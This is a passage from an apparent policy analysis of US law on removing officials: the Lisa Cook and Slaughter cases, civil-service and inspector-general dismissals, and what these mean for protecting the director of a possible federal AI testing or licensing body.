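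The list probably protects an official better than "cause" does. Justice Thomas cited *Collins v. Yellen*, a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, for the view that "for cause" gives weaker protection. Manners and Menand read all three listed grounds as concerning how an official does the job. A private mortgage from before the appointment does not fit easily under any of them, which is why Cook wanted the Court to read the list into the Federal Reserve Act. But a minister could still try to present an unwelcome test result as incompetent work.

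A list of grounds can still fail to protect an official if Congress drafts it badly. The statute in *Shurtleff v. United States* (1903) allowed the President to remove an appraiser for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The President removed Shurtleff without giving a reason or holding a hearing, and the Supreme Court upheld the removal because Congress had not clearly ruled out other reasons. Roberts pointed out that Shurtleff also had no fixed term. A legislature can guard against both problems by setting a term and stating that the listed grounds are the only ones. Judges of the US Tax Court, for example, have 15-year terms, and the President may remove them for the same three grounds "but for no other cause".

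Even after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the wording matters for the offices that Congress can still protect, for state and foreign legislatures, and for contracts.

### The dissents

Justice Thomas thought the majority had added a requirement of notice and a hearing that Congress left out. The removal clause mentions neither, yet Congress knew how to require them. In July 1935, a month before it restored the Federal Reserve's for-cause clause, it allowed removal of labour relations board members only "upon notice and hearing", and Thomas listed many similar statutes. He also argued that the majority had based its rule on one line from two old cases, both of which the dismissed officers lost. Several state courts of the period, he added, had held the opposite. California judges, for instance, read a for-cause clause to imply that an officer could be removed summarily.

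The Supreme Court majority answered that the two officers lost because they had no fixed terms, so the rule helped to decide their cases, and that Congress sometimes writes down what would apply anyway, to be safe. The majority could also point to the government's concession at oral argument that a statute with listed grounds requires notice and a hearing. That concession badly hurt the government, because the old cases stated the rule for listed grounds and for fixed terms in the same sentence. Thomas's argument from the text is still serious, and its four votes out of nine are a warning to anyone drafting a new law, who can write the hearing into the statute in one sentence.

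Thomas also thought that the mortgage allegation easily amounted to cause. He wrote that a bank would have had grounds to remove a loan officer for the same conduct. He would have had the courts presume that the President's reasons were valid and that the facts behind them were true, and he noted that Cook had offered no evidence to the contrary. Roberts replied that she had been unable to dispute the charges properly without notice and a chance to respond.

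On reinstatement, Thomas argued that the Supreme Court had never before upheld an order blocking a president's removal of an executive officer. Older cases stated without exceptions that courts of equity, which issue such orders, have no power over the removal of public officers, and he saw no basis for the majority's distinction between temporary and final orders. His more fundamental argument was that the Constitution lets the President remove anyone who exercises executive power. He thought an official whom voters cannot remove even through the President does not answer to the public at all. That concern is weaker for officials who only measure and report.

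Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, objected mainly that the Court had decided too much. The lawsuit was three weeks old when it reached the Court, the record was thin, and the case then made no progress for nine months. He would have ruled only on the district court's two grounds, both of which he thought were wrong.

Justice Barrett found that the majority's ruling did not match its statement that the President could try again after a proper hearing. The district court's order barred Cook's removal "on the basis of the grounds" in the dismissal letter, and those grounds were mortgage fraud. Read literally, the order would stop the President from removing her for fraud even after a full trial. The majority read it as blocking only the dismissal of 25 August. Barrett's reading fits the wording better, but the majority's reading left the President free to start again, and he did.

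### The committee of inquiry

In October 2026 Trump set up a three-member committee to investigate whether Cook had made false statements on mortgage documents and to recommend whether there is cause to dismiss her. *Trump appoints committee to investigate statements by the Fed's Lisa Cook* (Breuninger, 2026) reports that all three members are executive branch officials and that the presidential memorandum mentions no outside, independent arbiters. The members are Kevin Hassett, the President's top economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, then acting head of the Office of Government Ethics and Trump's choice for Labor Secretary. The memorandum required Cook to answer the committee's questions at the White House on 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's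 Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026).

Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, replied that the committee was "demonstrably biased". As Rugaber reported, Lowell pointed out that Hassett had already said there was cause to fire her. He also complained that the additional allegations were unspecified and the timetable for disclosing evidence was unclear. He wrote that Cook would be at meetings in Europe on 5 November and could not appear until after the Federal Reserve's policy meeting of 8 and 9 December.

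On 3 November administration officials warned that the committee "reserves the right to draw adverse inferences" if Cook stayed away, meaning it might treat her absence as a sign that she had no good answer. Three days later she and the Justice Department jointly asked the judge to pause her lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026). EconoTimes' *Lisa Cook Declines Dec. 14 Hearing in White House Removal Inquiry* (2026) reported that the committee moved its hearing to 14 December. On 17 November Lowell released a letter declining that date too. He wrote that Cook had no legal obligation to take part in an unfair hearing and that the panel seemed to be a façade for "a predetermined decision", according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

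The White House has a reasonable case for proceeding in this way. The Supreme Court told the President what process Cook was owed, and a hearing in person before three officials goes beyond the exchange of documents that Roberts thought could be enough. There is also a precedent in President Taft's "committee of inquiry", which he convened before dismissing two customs appraisers and which Roberts cited as an example of more process than the law requires. The new date respects the one constraint that Lowell had given for December. The statute gives the decision to the President, so somebody who answers to him will always be involved. The charge also matters, because if Cook knowingly promised two lenders that she would live in two different places, many people would doubt her fitness to regulate banks. She went to court partly because nobody had heard her side, and she has now turned down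 a chance to give it.

Cook's objections are also reasonable. A committee member who has already announced a conclusion is poorly placed to weigh the evidence. Cook cannot prepare a defence against unspecified allegations, and adding new ones looks rather like the wide search for a fault described earlier. Breuninger reported that Trump had also recently blamed a "hostile" Federal Reserve board for not lowering interest rates, which suggests that he would prefer a different governor. But he could be right about the mortgages even if he is pursuing the charge because of interest rates.

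### What is a hearing worth without a neutral fact-finder?

Even a hearing before the accuser's own appointees has some value, because it requires the accuser to put the charge in writing and show some evidence, and it creates a record that a court can examine later. The time it takes may also expose a weak case. But Roberts acknowledged that a response from Cook might not have changed the President's mind, and the Supreme Court's ruling does not require the person who hears the response to be neutral.

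A neutral panel's finding gives outsiders evidence about whether a charge is true. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the hypothetical director made serious false claims. Suppose also that a neutral panel finds against 90% of guilty directors and 10% of innocent ones. If the panel finds against her, the outsider should raise the probability of guilt to 90%.

Now suppose there is a 70% chance that the panel decided against her before the hearing began, and a 30% chance that it is neutral. It will find against a guilty director with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, and against an innocent one with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. After a finding against her, the probability of guilt is only

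0.97 / (0.97 + 0.73) ≈ 0.57, or about 57%.

The hearing has barely changed the outsider's estimate of the probability that she is guilty, which started at 50%. If the same panel clears her instead, the outsider should believe it, because a panel that had already decided against her would never have cleared her. The probability of guilt then falls to 10%, the same as if a neutral panel had cleared her.

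The numbers are invented, but they show why a minister with an honest case should also want a neutral panel. Even if the director did make false claims, a finding by the minister's own subordinates will convince few people who didn't already believe the minister.

Adverse inferences have a similar weakness, because an official's absence is evidence of guilt only if guilty officials are more likely than innocent ones to stay away. When the panel seems biased, an innocent official also has good reasons to refuse. Attending may lend the panel credibility, and where someone has sent the accusation to prosecutors, as Pulte did, anything she says could be used in a criminal case. But if she refuses, a court may later decide that she gave up her opportunity to respond. A written reply that answers the charge and records her objections to the panel would reduce that risk, and Roberts's opinion suggests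 that a written exchange can satisfy the law.

Much therefore depends on how closely a court examines the facts after the committee has reported, which the ruling leaves open. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote that the executive branch may "determine and assess the facts" and that courts may then review the grounds for removal. Roberts described the review as deferential, though he added, in words from the census case, that judges need not be more naive than ordinary citizens. If judges accept the committee's findings unless they are plainly unreasonable, a biased committee will in effect settle the case, but if they hear the evidence afresh, the judge becomes the neutral fact-finder and the committee's bias matters much less.

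The criminal inquiry into Jerome Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve until 2026, faced an outside check sooner. The Justice Department sought to investigate his brief testimony about a costly building renovation. Rugaber reported that a judge threw out the subpoenas, which are orders to hand over evidence or testify, and that the inquiry later ended. Cook's committee, by contrast, can hold its hearing and make its recommendation without first persuading a judge.

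Congress has sometimes required a neutral body to find cause before an official can be dismissed. Justice Thomas's list of statutes includes one for administrative law judges, who hear disputes inside federal agencies. An agency can bring a charge against a judge, but it may remove the judge only if a separate body, the Merit Systems Protection Board, establishes good cause on the record after offering a hearing. This works only as long as the board itself is independent. President Trump removed a board member, Cathy Harris, who is one of the two officials in the *Wilcox* case. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court blocked the order that had let her keep serving while she sued.

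## Which US agencies can still be shielded from dismissal at will?

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law. The FTC's statute let him remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he accused them of none of these. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that the Constitution allowed him to dismiss them. The stated reason was almost certainly the real one, so the dismissals were not pretextual.

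Slaughter sued to get her post back, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three. It held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot protect FTC commissioners from removal at will. Dozens of other agencies have similar protection. Where an agency loses that protection, its head gains little by proving that a charge was false, because the President can dismiss them without one.

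### From a postmaster to the Federal Trade Commission

The modern dispute began when President Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. In *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court struck that law down. Chief Justice Taft, a former president, reasoned that a president cannot execute the laws alone and must be able to remove "those for whom he can not continue to be responsible". The law had given the Senate a veto without limiting the President's reasons for dismissal, so lawyers could still argue about whether Congress may require a good reason.

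In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to shield members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal at will. President Roosevelt wanted an FTC that was friendlier to his New Deal, and he dismissed a conservative commissioner, William Humphrey, without naming a cause. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for back pay. The Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It accepted that a president may remove "purely executive" officers at will, but held that the FTC exercised no part of the executive power. It reasoned that the FTC was helping Congress when it wrote reports and filled in the details of a statute, and acting somewhat like a court when it decided cases. Congress then created many more agencies on the same pattern.

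*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) concerned an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials and whom the Attorney General could remove only for good cause. Prosecution is plainly an executive job, so the Court could not reuse its reasoning from 1935, but it upheld the protection because the President kept enough control to do his own job. Both sides in Slaughter's case drew on *Morrison*. The Court had extended protection to a new kind of officer, but it had also conceded in a footnote that even the FTC's 1935 powers would now count as executive "at least to some degree", which undercut the reason Humphrey's estate had won.

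The Court later became more sceptical of these protections. In 2010 it struck down a double layer of protection from dismissal at the board that oversees company auditors, and in 2020 it struck down protection for the consumer finance bureau's single director. Neither ruling ended protection for commissions with several members.

### The interim orders of 2025

Lower courts still followed *Humphrey's Executor* in 2025 and reinstated several officials whom Trump had dismissed. The Supreme Court suspended these rulings before it had changed the law. Its May 2025 order against the two board members in *Trump v. Wilcox* also set the Federal Reserve apart as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", as the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads* reported. In *Trump v. Boyle* in July, the Court let Trump remove three members of the Consumer Product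 Safety Commission whom a district judge had reinstated. The majority thought their case was like *Wilcox*, and added that interim orders do not settle the law but should guide lower courts in similar cases.

On 22 September, the Supreme Court's order in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025) also suspended Slaughter's reinstatement and scheduled her case for full argument. She was then out of office for nine months, although a precedent still formally protected her. Justice Kagan had complained in *Wilcox* that the Court was using emergency orders to revise existing law. The Court's worry about disruption was a practical reason for these orders, but an overseer in this position loses the post when the judges predict that the law will change, possibly long before they explain why.

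### The majority's argument and the dissent's replies

Chief Justice Roberts began his opinion in *Slaughter* with the Constitution's text, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. Many early state governors could act only with a council's consent, and the framers rejected that model because it had produced weak government. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, agreed that there is only one president but denied that "executive Power" included a right to dismiss officials free of limits set by lawmakers. Parliament had often restricted the English Crown's power to remove officers, and the only removal procedure in the Constitution is impeachment by Congress. Alexander Hamilton, who favoured a single executive, also wrote that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint" officers. Roberts answered that Hamilton may have meant "replace",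 and that Hamilton later described removal as part of the executive power.

Roberts next argued that officers who use this power are the President's assistants and must answer to him. Sotomayor replied that they already did to a considerable extent. The President chooses the FTC's chair, can influence its budget and could always remove a commissioner who neglected the job. The agency's priorities had also shifted with each recent administration. She also read the President's duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" as an obligation to follow statutes, including those that protect officials.

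Roberts then argued that officers answer to the President only if he can remove them at will. His main evidence was from 1789, when the First Congress deleted a clause that made the Secretary of Foreign Affairs "removable by the President", because the clause might suggest that Congress was granting a power the President already had. Roberts reasoned that if the power comes from the Constitution, Congress cannot limit it, just as it cannot limit pardons. Sotomayor objected that the main question in 1789 was whether the Senate had to consent to removals, and that no version of the bill dealt with limits on the President's reasons. Her reading fits the 1789 bill better, but Roberts's has some support from James Madison, who said in the debate that Congress had "no right to diminish or modify" executive power.

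Sotomayor did not really dispute the last premise, that the FTC exercises executive power. She pointed out that the agency could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions in 1935, when the Court upheld its commissioners' protection from dismissal at will. She suggested that if Congress had since given the FTC too much power, the Court could take away the extra powers and leave the protection in place.

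Sotomayor thought the majority should have kept a rule Congress had relied on for ninety years, even if the majority was right about the Constitution. Within weeks of the 1935 ruling, for example, the House of Representatives added the same protection to the bill creating the labour relations board. Roberts answered that Congress cannot acquire a power that belongs to the President by using it for a long time. Justice Gorsuch joined him but worried about the result. Congress gave these agencies wide powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it thought presidents would not control them. Presidents now do, and Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to take the powers back.

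### Voters can punish a president but not a protected expert

The strongest argument for removal at will is based on elections rather than the history of 1789. Suppose a protected commission bans a model that researchers were using to design medicines, or approves one that criminals then use to attack hospitals. Voters are furious, but they didn't elect the commissioners, whose terms may outlast the President's. The President can truthfully say that he had no power to dismiss them for a bad decision, and members of Congress can say that they only wrote the general law. Roberts quoted Hamilton's warning that when several people share executive power, the public often cannot tell whom to blame. If the President could dismiss the commissioners at will, he would have to defend either their decision or his own decision to remove them.

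Protection from dismissal also does not guarantee neutral expertise. Roberts argued that agencies shielded from the President often become more subservient to Congress, and cited an article that Justice Kagan, one of the dissenters, wrote before she was a judge. Gorsuch used the example of Humphrey, a former congressman who seems to have got his post through party loyalty and had close ties to lumber businesses that the FTC had investigated. Even real experts have to make choices that expertise cannot settle, such as how much risk of a cyberattack a country should accept in return for faster medical research. A panel of engineers can estimate the risk, but has no obvious right to decide for a public that disagrees.

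However, elections are a crude way to hold anyone responsible. Voters choose a president on many issues at once, and a second-term president cannot run again, although voters can still punish the president's party. Sotomayor added that stability and impartiality are constitutional values too. She cited Justice Joseph Story, who feared in 1833 that an unlimited power to remove officials could turn them into the "mere tools and creatures" of a president.

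The accountability argument is also much weaker for people who only measure. Voters can judge a president's decision to allow a dangerous model only if they find out that the model was dangerous. In the essay Roberts relied on, Hamilton similarly counted the "opportunity of discovering with facility and clearness the misconduct" of officials among the public's main safeguards. A president who can dismiss whoever reports a failed test can also keep voters from learning about the failure. However, evaluators also choose which dangers to test for and what counts as a failure, and some of those choices are political. An elected official could make those choices openly and in advance, and leave the evaluators to report the results.

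### What counts as executive power?

Roberts identified three kinds of executive power at the FTC. It issues rules that bind companies, it investigates companies and decides cases against them in its own hearings, and it sues them in federal court. He wrote more generally that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. He also rejected the idea that a power can be only partly executive. On his account, the 1935 ruling survives only for agencies with "no part of the executive power", which need not be under the President's control. A body that mostly does research could therefore lose its protection because of one modest enforcement power.

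The majority did not rule on specialised courts such as the Tax Court. It allowed that some functions traditionally handled outside the executive branch may be different, and gave the example of the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in *Trump v. Cook*. Roberts also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Sotomayor found these exceptions hard to explain. She asked why the Tax Court should be exempt if an agency exercises executive power whenever it decides a case, and why other functions do not qualify if central banking needs protection from politics.

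For technical overseers, the most important uncertainty is whether investigation counts as an executive power. Roberts listed investigative powers among those that are "quintessentially executive". But he also cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case about the Federal Election Commission, in which the Court said that powers of "an investigative and informative nature" may merely help Congress to legislate. The two statements may be compatible, since an inquiry that prepares a penalty against a company looks executive, while one that informs a future law resembles the work of a congressional committee. Many investigators do both kinds of work. Sotomayor thought the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, would probably come under the President's control.

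Before *Slaughter*, an appeals court suggested that a narrow exception might remain. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, ruling against the two officials in the *Wilcox* case, wrote that the 1935 precedent might now cover only agencies with "purely advisory functions", such as the US Commission on Civil Rights.

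### Can the government dismiss inferior officers without restriction?

*Slaughter* concerned a principal officer, one of an agency's top officials. Inferior officers also exercise some government authority, but under a more senior official. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court held that when Congress lets the head of a department appoint inferior officers, it may also restrict their removal. More recently, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Court described this exception as covering inferior officers "with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority".

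The majority in *Slaughter* did not say whether the exception survives. Sotomayor doubted that the majority's reasoning could be limited to principal officers, because Roberts had quoted Madison's view that even the "lowest officers" should depend on the President. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad" and did not exempt civil servants, though she noted that other precedents protect them.

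The leading case involves Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, two assistant chief immigration judges. Despite their title, they worked for the Justice Department, which dismissed them on 14 February 2025 without giving a reason. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that supports them, says civil service law required a cause and at least 30 days' notice. The department replied that Article II of the Constitution, which covers the presidency, allowed the Attorney General to dismiss inferior officers without restriction.

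An administrative judge ordered the Department of Justice to reinstate the dismissed immigration judges. In *Jackler and Jaroch Consolidation v. Department of Justice* (2026), the two remaining members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil service appeals, reversed that decision on 20 March. They found that immigration judges exercise significant adjudicative and policymaking authority, for example by granting asylum, so their statutory protection could not apply. The board members then dismissed the appeals for lack of jurisdiction.

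The last step matters a great deal for pretext because nobody examined why the department wanted the two judges out. In an ordinary civil service case, the agency has to prove its charge. Three months earlier, an appeals court had held in the ruling by Katsas that the President could dismiss the Board's members at will. This put the Board in an awkward position, but it does not show that anyone pressured its members.

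Government Executive (2026) reported in June that hundreds of Justice Department employees had received "Article II" dismissals since Trump returned to office. They included prosecutors from cases about the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021 and employees who had worked on investigations of Trump. Also in June, the full Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the Board's decisions, agreed to hear the immigration judges' case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026).

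Members of Congress who support the judges argue that *Slaughter* does not control the case because it was about principal officers. They also warn that the Board's reasoning has no clear limit, since many career employees exercise some authority, according to *Federal Workforce Caucus Co-Chairs File Amicus Brief Defending Civil Service Protections*, from Senator Van Hollen's office. The Board had anticipated this concern and wrote that the department's argument does not apply to the many employees who are not inferior officers, but it left a later panel to decide who those employees are.

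The case was still open in early December 2026. On 27 October, Ricketts (2026) wrote in *Quick Take* that the Federal Circuit would hear argument in less than two months. She worried that *Rogoff v. Trump*, which was moving quickly through the Ninth Circuit, might reach the Supreme Court first and produce a worse result for civil servants. On 4 December, Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* that a judge had let another such lawsuit proceed.

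The government can also weaken civil servants' protection without winning any of these cases. Civil service law exempts some policy-related posts from its usual safeguards, and Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that a 2026 rule extended this exemption to "tens of thousands" more posts.

### Three versions of an AI body

Congress could create an AI body with a director whom the President appoints and who can be removed only for cause. How well this protects the director would depend mainly on the body's powers over companies.

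A body that can block a model's release is the most likely to lose its director's protection from dismissal at will. If it issues the order itself, it decides a case against a private company, and if it asks a judge for the order, it brings an enforcement suit. Both are executive powers under *Slaughter*, so the protection would almost certainly fail. The director would also badly need that protection, because a single order could cost a powerful company a lot of money and give it a reason to want the director gone.

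A licensing body is hardly safer. It would decide applications and probably write binding rules on what counts as a safe model, and refusing a licence has much the same effect as blocking a release. Congress might create a separate panel to hear only appeals against refusals, and try to protect it by modelling it on the Tax Court. Nobody knows whether that would work, since the Supreme Court has not explained what makes the Tax Court different.

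A body that only tests models and publishes the results has the best chance of being shielded. It imposes no duties or penalties, and its reports could help Congress to legislate, which fits both *Buckley* and Katsas's suggestion about advisory agencies. But if it sits inside a government department and mostly helps that department to regulate, the argument that it assists Congress is much weaker.

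The head of a department could also appoint the director, who would then be an inferior officer or an ordinary employee. A director who only runs tests has limited duties and makes little policy, so *Perkins* would support for-cause protection even if some of the work is executive. A director who grants licences looks more like the immigration judges. But this protection depends on how the pending cases are decided, and the President could still dismiss the director's superior.

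Small additions to a testing body's powers could change whether its officials can be shielded from dismissal at will. For example, Congress might bar companies from releasing a model that fails the body's test. The evaluators would do the same work, but their results would now bind companies. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court found that an official who reported to Congress was exercising executive power because the budget cuts he calculated bound the President. A court could well treat a binding safety test the same way.

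A testing body that relies on companies to volunteer their models may never see the most dangerous ones. If Congress lets it demand access and fine companies that refuse, a court would probably call that power over private parties executive, and the body's director could lose protection from removal at will. That protection would be easier to defend if the body could demand access only for reports to Congress and could not impose penalties itself, but no court has ruled on such an arrangement since *Slaughter*.

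## Did the notice-and-reasons rule protect inspectors general?

Where Congress cannot forbid dismissal at will, it may still be able to make a president explain a dismissal in advance. It has tried this with inspectors general, whom the President may remove for any reason but must first tell Congress why. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 of them without giving Congress advance notice or reasons.

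Inspectors general work inside the agencies they audit. More than 70 federal agencies have a permanent, nonpartisan office of inspector general, which reports its findings to both the head of the agency and Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Inspectors General*. In the large departments, the President appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent, and by law must disregard political affiliation and choose only on integrity and relevant skill. Inspectors general have no fixed term, and many have stayed on when the presidency changed hands. Phyllis Fong, whom George W. Bush appointed at the Department of Agriculture in 2002, still held the job 22 years later.

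### How Congress tightened the rule

The Inspector General Act of 1978, passed after Watergate, let the President remove an inspector general but required him to give both houses of Congress his reasons. It set no deadline, so he could explain the removal afterwards. A 2008 amendment required him to send his reasons at least 30 days before the removal. Congress still could not veto the decision, but its members now had a month to ask questions, and the inspector general could use that time to finish a report or brief a committee.

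Trump removed five inspectors general in 2020, according to *Undoing Accountability* (Pasternak, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. One of them, Michael Atkinson, said Trump had fired him for properly handling a whistleblower's complaint. The only reason Trump gave for the 2020 dismissals was a "loss of confidence", according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* (2025). That phrase could cover almost any motive, including displeasure with an inspector general for doing the job well. In 2022 Congress therefore required "the substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for each removal.

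Congress did not define a good reason, and the rationale does not have to amount to cause. Congress also did not appoint anyone to check whether the stated reason is true. A president could comply by admitting in writing that he disliked someone's reports, and he could probably also get away with a detailed letter about an expenses error that he did not care about. The rule relies on presidents being reluctant to put a bad reason in writing, but that reluctance also gives them a motive to find a pretext.

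### Seventeen dismissals by email

Late on Friday 24 January 2025, the White House personnel office sent 17 inspectors general near-identical two-sentence emails. According to Pasternak, these told each of them that "due to changing priorities your position as Inspector General" was terminated immediately. The agencies then cut off their email accounts, phones and building passes. Trump kept only two of the inspectors general at Cabinet departments. He had not notified Congress, and "changing priorities" could not be a case-specific reason for dismissing 17 different people.

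Trump told reporters the next day that such removals were "a very common thing to do". Eight of the dismissed officials disputed this in their lawsuit, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (Storch, Missal, Grimm and colleagues, 2025), pointing out that every new president since 1989 had kept the inspectors general he inherited, including Trump himself in 2017. There was an older precedent, since President Reagan had removed his in 1981.

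Trump also said "I don't know them" and "They're not my people", Pasternak reports. The White House called the inspectors general "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). These explanations differ but could all be sincere, because a president who thinks the watchdogs he inherited are partisan will want his own. The explanations fit some of the inspectors general badly, however. For example, during his first term Trump had nominated Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, to a similar post at the National Security Agency.

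A mass dismissal also makes individual motives hard to trace. If a president wanted to remove one inspector general over one report, dismissing 16 others the same evening would hide that motive well. There is no evidence that Trump did this, but the emails would look the same if he had.

The motive is easier to guess in the case of Paul Martin, inspector general of the US Agency for International Development, who had kept his job through the January dismissals. On 10 February he published a warning that staff cuts and a funding freeze had undermined checks on $8.2 billion of undistributed humanitarian aid. The warning directly criticised one of the new administration's main policies, and Trump fired him the next day.

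### Why the judge reinstated nobody

The eight inspectors general sued on 12 February 2025 and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Ana Reyes refused it the same day, after a ten-minute hearing in which she threatened to penalise them if they did not withdraw the request, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires HHS Inspector General*. She ruled on the main request on 24 September.

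She found that Trump had broken the law, and called this "obvious". Nobody had to prove his motive, because Congress had received neither the notice nor the reasons. Trevor Murray, by contrast, spent more than a decade trying to prove why UBS had fired him.

Reinstatement was much harder to get. The eight wanted a permanent injunction, a court order that would put them back in office until Trump complied with the Act. For that they had to show irreparable harm, which means harm that a later payment cannot make good. A president who follows the Act can remove an inspector general after 30 days, so Reyes reasoned that the breach had deprived each of them of 30 days in the job, which she did not consider irreparable. She added that if she reinstated them, Trump could send proper notices and lawfully remove them a month later. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* records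 that at a hearing in March she had also worried that he could put them on leave in the meantime.

Losing a watchdog may harm the public more than it harms the dismissed officials, but Reyes answered that any such harm "would affect the institution" and that it was unclear how this could give an individual a right to reinstatement. The offices were also still operating under acting heads. By then the Senate had confirmed some successors, which made reinstatement harder still, according to FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*. Lisa Cook had a much stronger case when she sought interim reinstatement at the Federal Reserve, because she had for-cause protection and a fixed term.

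View from Three Capitals' *Why is a Federal District Court not Enforcing the Rule of Law?* (2025), a blog post, objects that Reyes relied on what Trump could do without considering whether he would. Trump had claimed that the Constitution let him ignore the notice rule, so he might have refused to send notices. The post also points out that the eight inspectors general had by then been out of office for months, not 30 days.

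To remove the eight inspectors general lawfully, Trump would have had to give Congress detailed reasons for each dismissal, which was the purpose of the 2022 amendment. Reyes in effect treated this requirement as a formality. Congress could have checked any reasons he gave, and the eight could have stayed if he had refused to give them. But Reyes was applying the ordinary test for an injunction, and Congress had not specified in the Act that a removal without notice is void. Eight short letters might also have satisfied the Act, since it sets no standard for the reasons.

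### The administration's defence

Government lawyers argued mainly that the notice rule violates the Constitution because it interferes with the President's power to remove executive officials. Law360's *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al* (2025) reported that they also argued the Act does not require the President to wait 30 days after notifying Congress. The second argument did not help them much, since he had not notified Congress.

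Soskin (2025), a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, supported the government. He argued in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* that removal at will is "the overwhelming default rule" and that the narrow exceptions do not cover inspectors general. Florida and 19 other states also filed a brief for the government, while 29 Democratic senators supported the eight inspectors general.

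The defence is partly persuasive. Even Reyes called the President's authority to remove inspectors general "undisputed", and the notice rule can let someone he has already decided to remove keep access to a department's files for another month. But the rule only requires him to send a letter and wait a short time, and he can still remove anyone he likes. If even that requirement is unconstitutional, Congress has few ways to find out why an official who reports to it was removed.

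Reyes left the constitutional question undecided. She described limits on the President's removal power as "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice" and put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*. That ruling strengthened the government's position, but it concerned a law that limited the President's reasons for removing someone rather than one that required him to explain them. It is also unclear how the ruling applies to inspectors general, who mostly examine the government itself and report to Congress but also investigate fraud by private companies and individuals.

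After the *Slaughter* ruling, the two sides filed a joint report on 13 July 2026. A week later Reyes set a timetable for them to prepare motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial. Since reinstatement has been refused, the main practical issue left is back pay.

Another recent case shows that such a claim can still succeed. The Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, in an email that cited Article II of the Constitution. She alleged that the real reason was her father, the former FBI director James Comey. In October 2026, the judge in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026) held the dismissal unlawful and granted back pay, according to Law360's *Maurene Comey Illegally Fired, Entitled To Pay, Judge Holds*. But the law required cause to dismiss her, and the Attorney General appoints prosecutors like her.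 The eight inspectors general, by contrast, were presidential appointees, and Soskin argues that they are principal officers, like the commissioner in *Slaughter*.

If the eight inspectors general win but each lost only 30 days, as Reyes reasoned, a court might award each of them about a month's salary. That would hardly deter a president, especially as the money would come from public funds. The eight say that their removals had no legal effect and that they still hold their offices, which would support a much larger claim.

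### What the rule achieved

The rule did lead a court to find publicly that the President had broken the law. Mark Greenblatt, the dismissed inspector general of the Interior Department, did not join the lawsuit but welcomed the ruling. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs*, "As a nation of laws, that recognition matters." The finding also makes it harder to present the dismissals as routine.

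Reyes's ruling did not stop further breaches of the rule. The following month, Trump dismissed Parisa Salehi, the inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, again without proper notice or any rationale, according to Pasternak. By March 2026, Pasternak had counted 21 dismissals since Trump's return to office. Trump did notify Congress of a few of them, but Pasternak, a severe critic, considers the reasons extraordinarily weak.

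The rule is more useful when a president follows it. Presidents Obama and Biden each removed one inspector general. Obama's administration cited the official's behaviour and absences from Washington, and Biden acted after an investigation into a toxic workplace. Either allegation could have been a pretext, but both were specific enough for Congress and journalists to check.

### Who filled the vacancies

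In October 2025, more than three-quarters of the inspector general posts that the President fills were vacant. Of the first eight people to fill such posts since January 2025, six had held political or policy jobs under Trump, according to a Government Executive count reported by Pasternak. At least three had worked for the head of the agency they now oversee. Cheryl Mason, for example, was a senior adviser to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs until July 2025 and became his department's inspector general in August.

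Mason's job includes investigating her former boss, so outsiders have good reason to wonder how thoroughly she will do it. Still, someone who has worked in a department knows where to look for problems, and a former political appointee may report honestly. Thomas March Bell, now inspector general for health, told senators at his confirmation hearing that he would "support the initiatives" of the President and the health secretary. That is an odd promise from someone whose job is to look for waste, though an auditor who supports a programme may still find waste in it.

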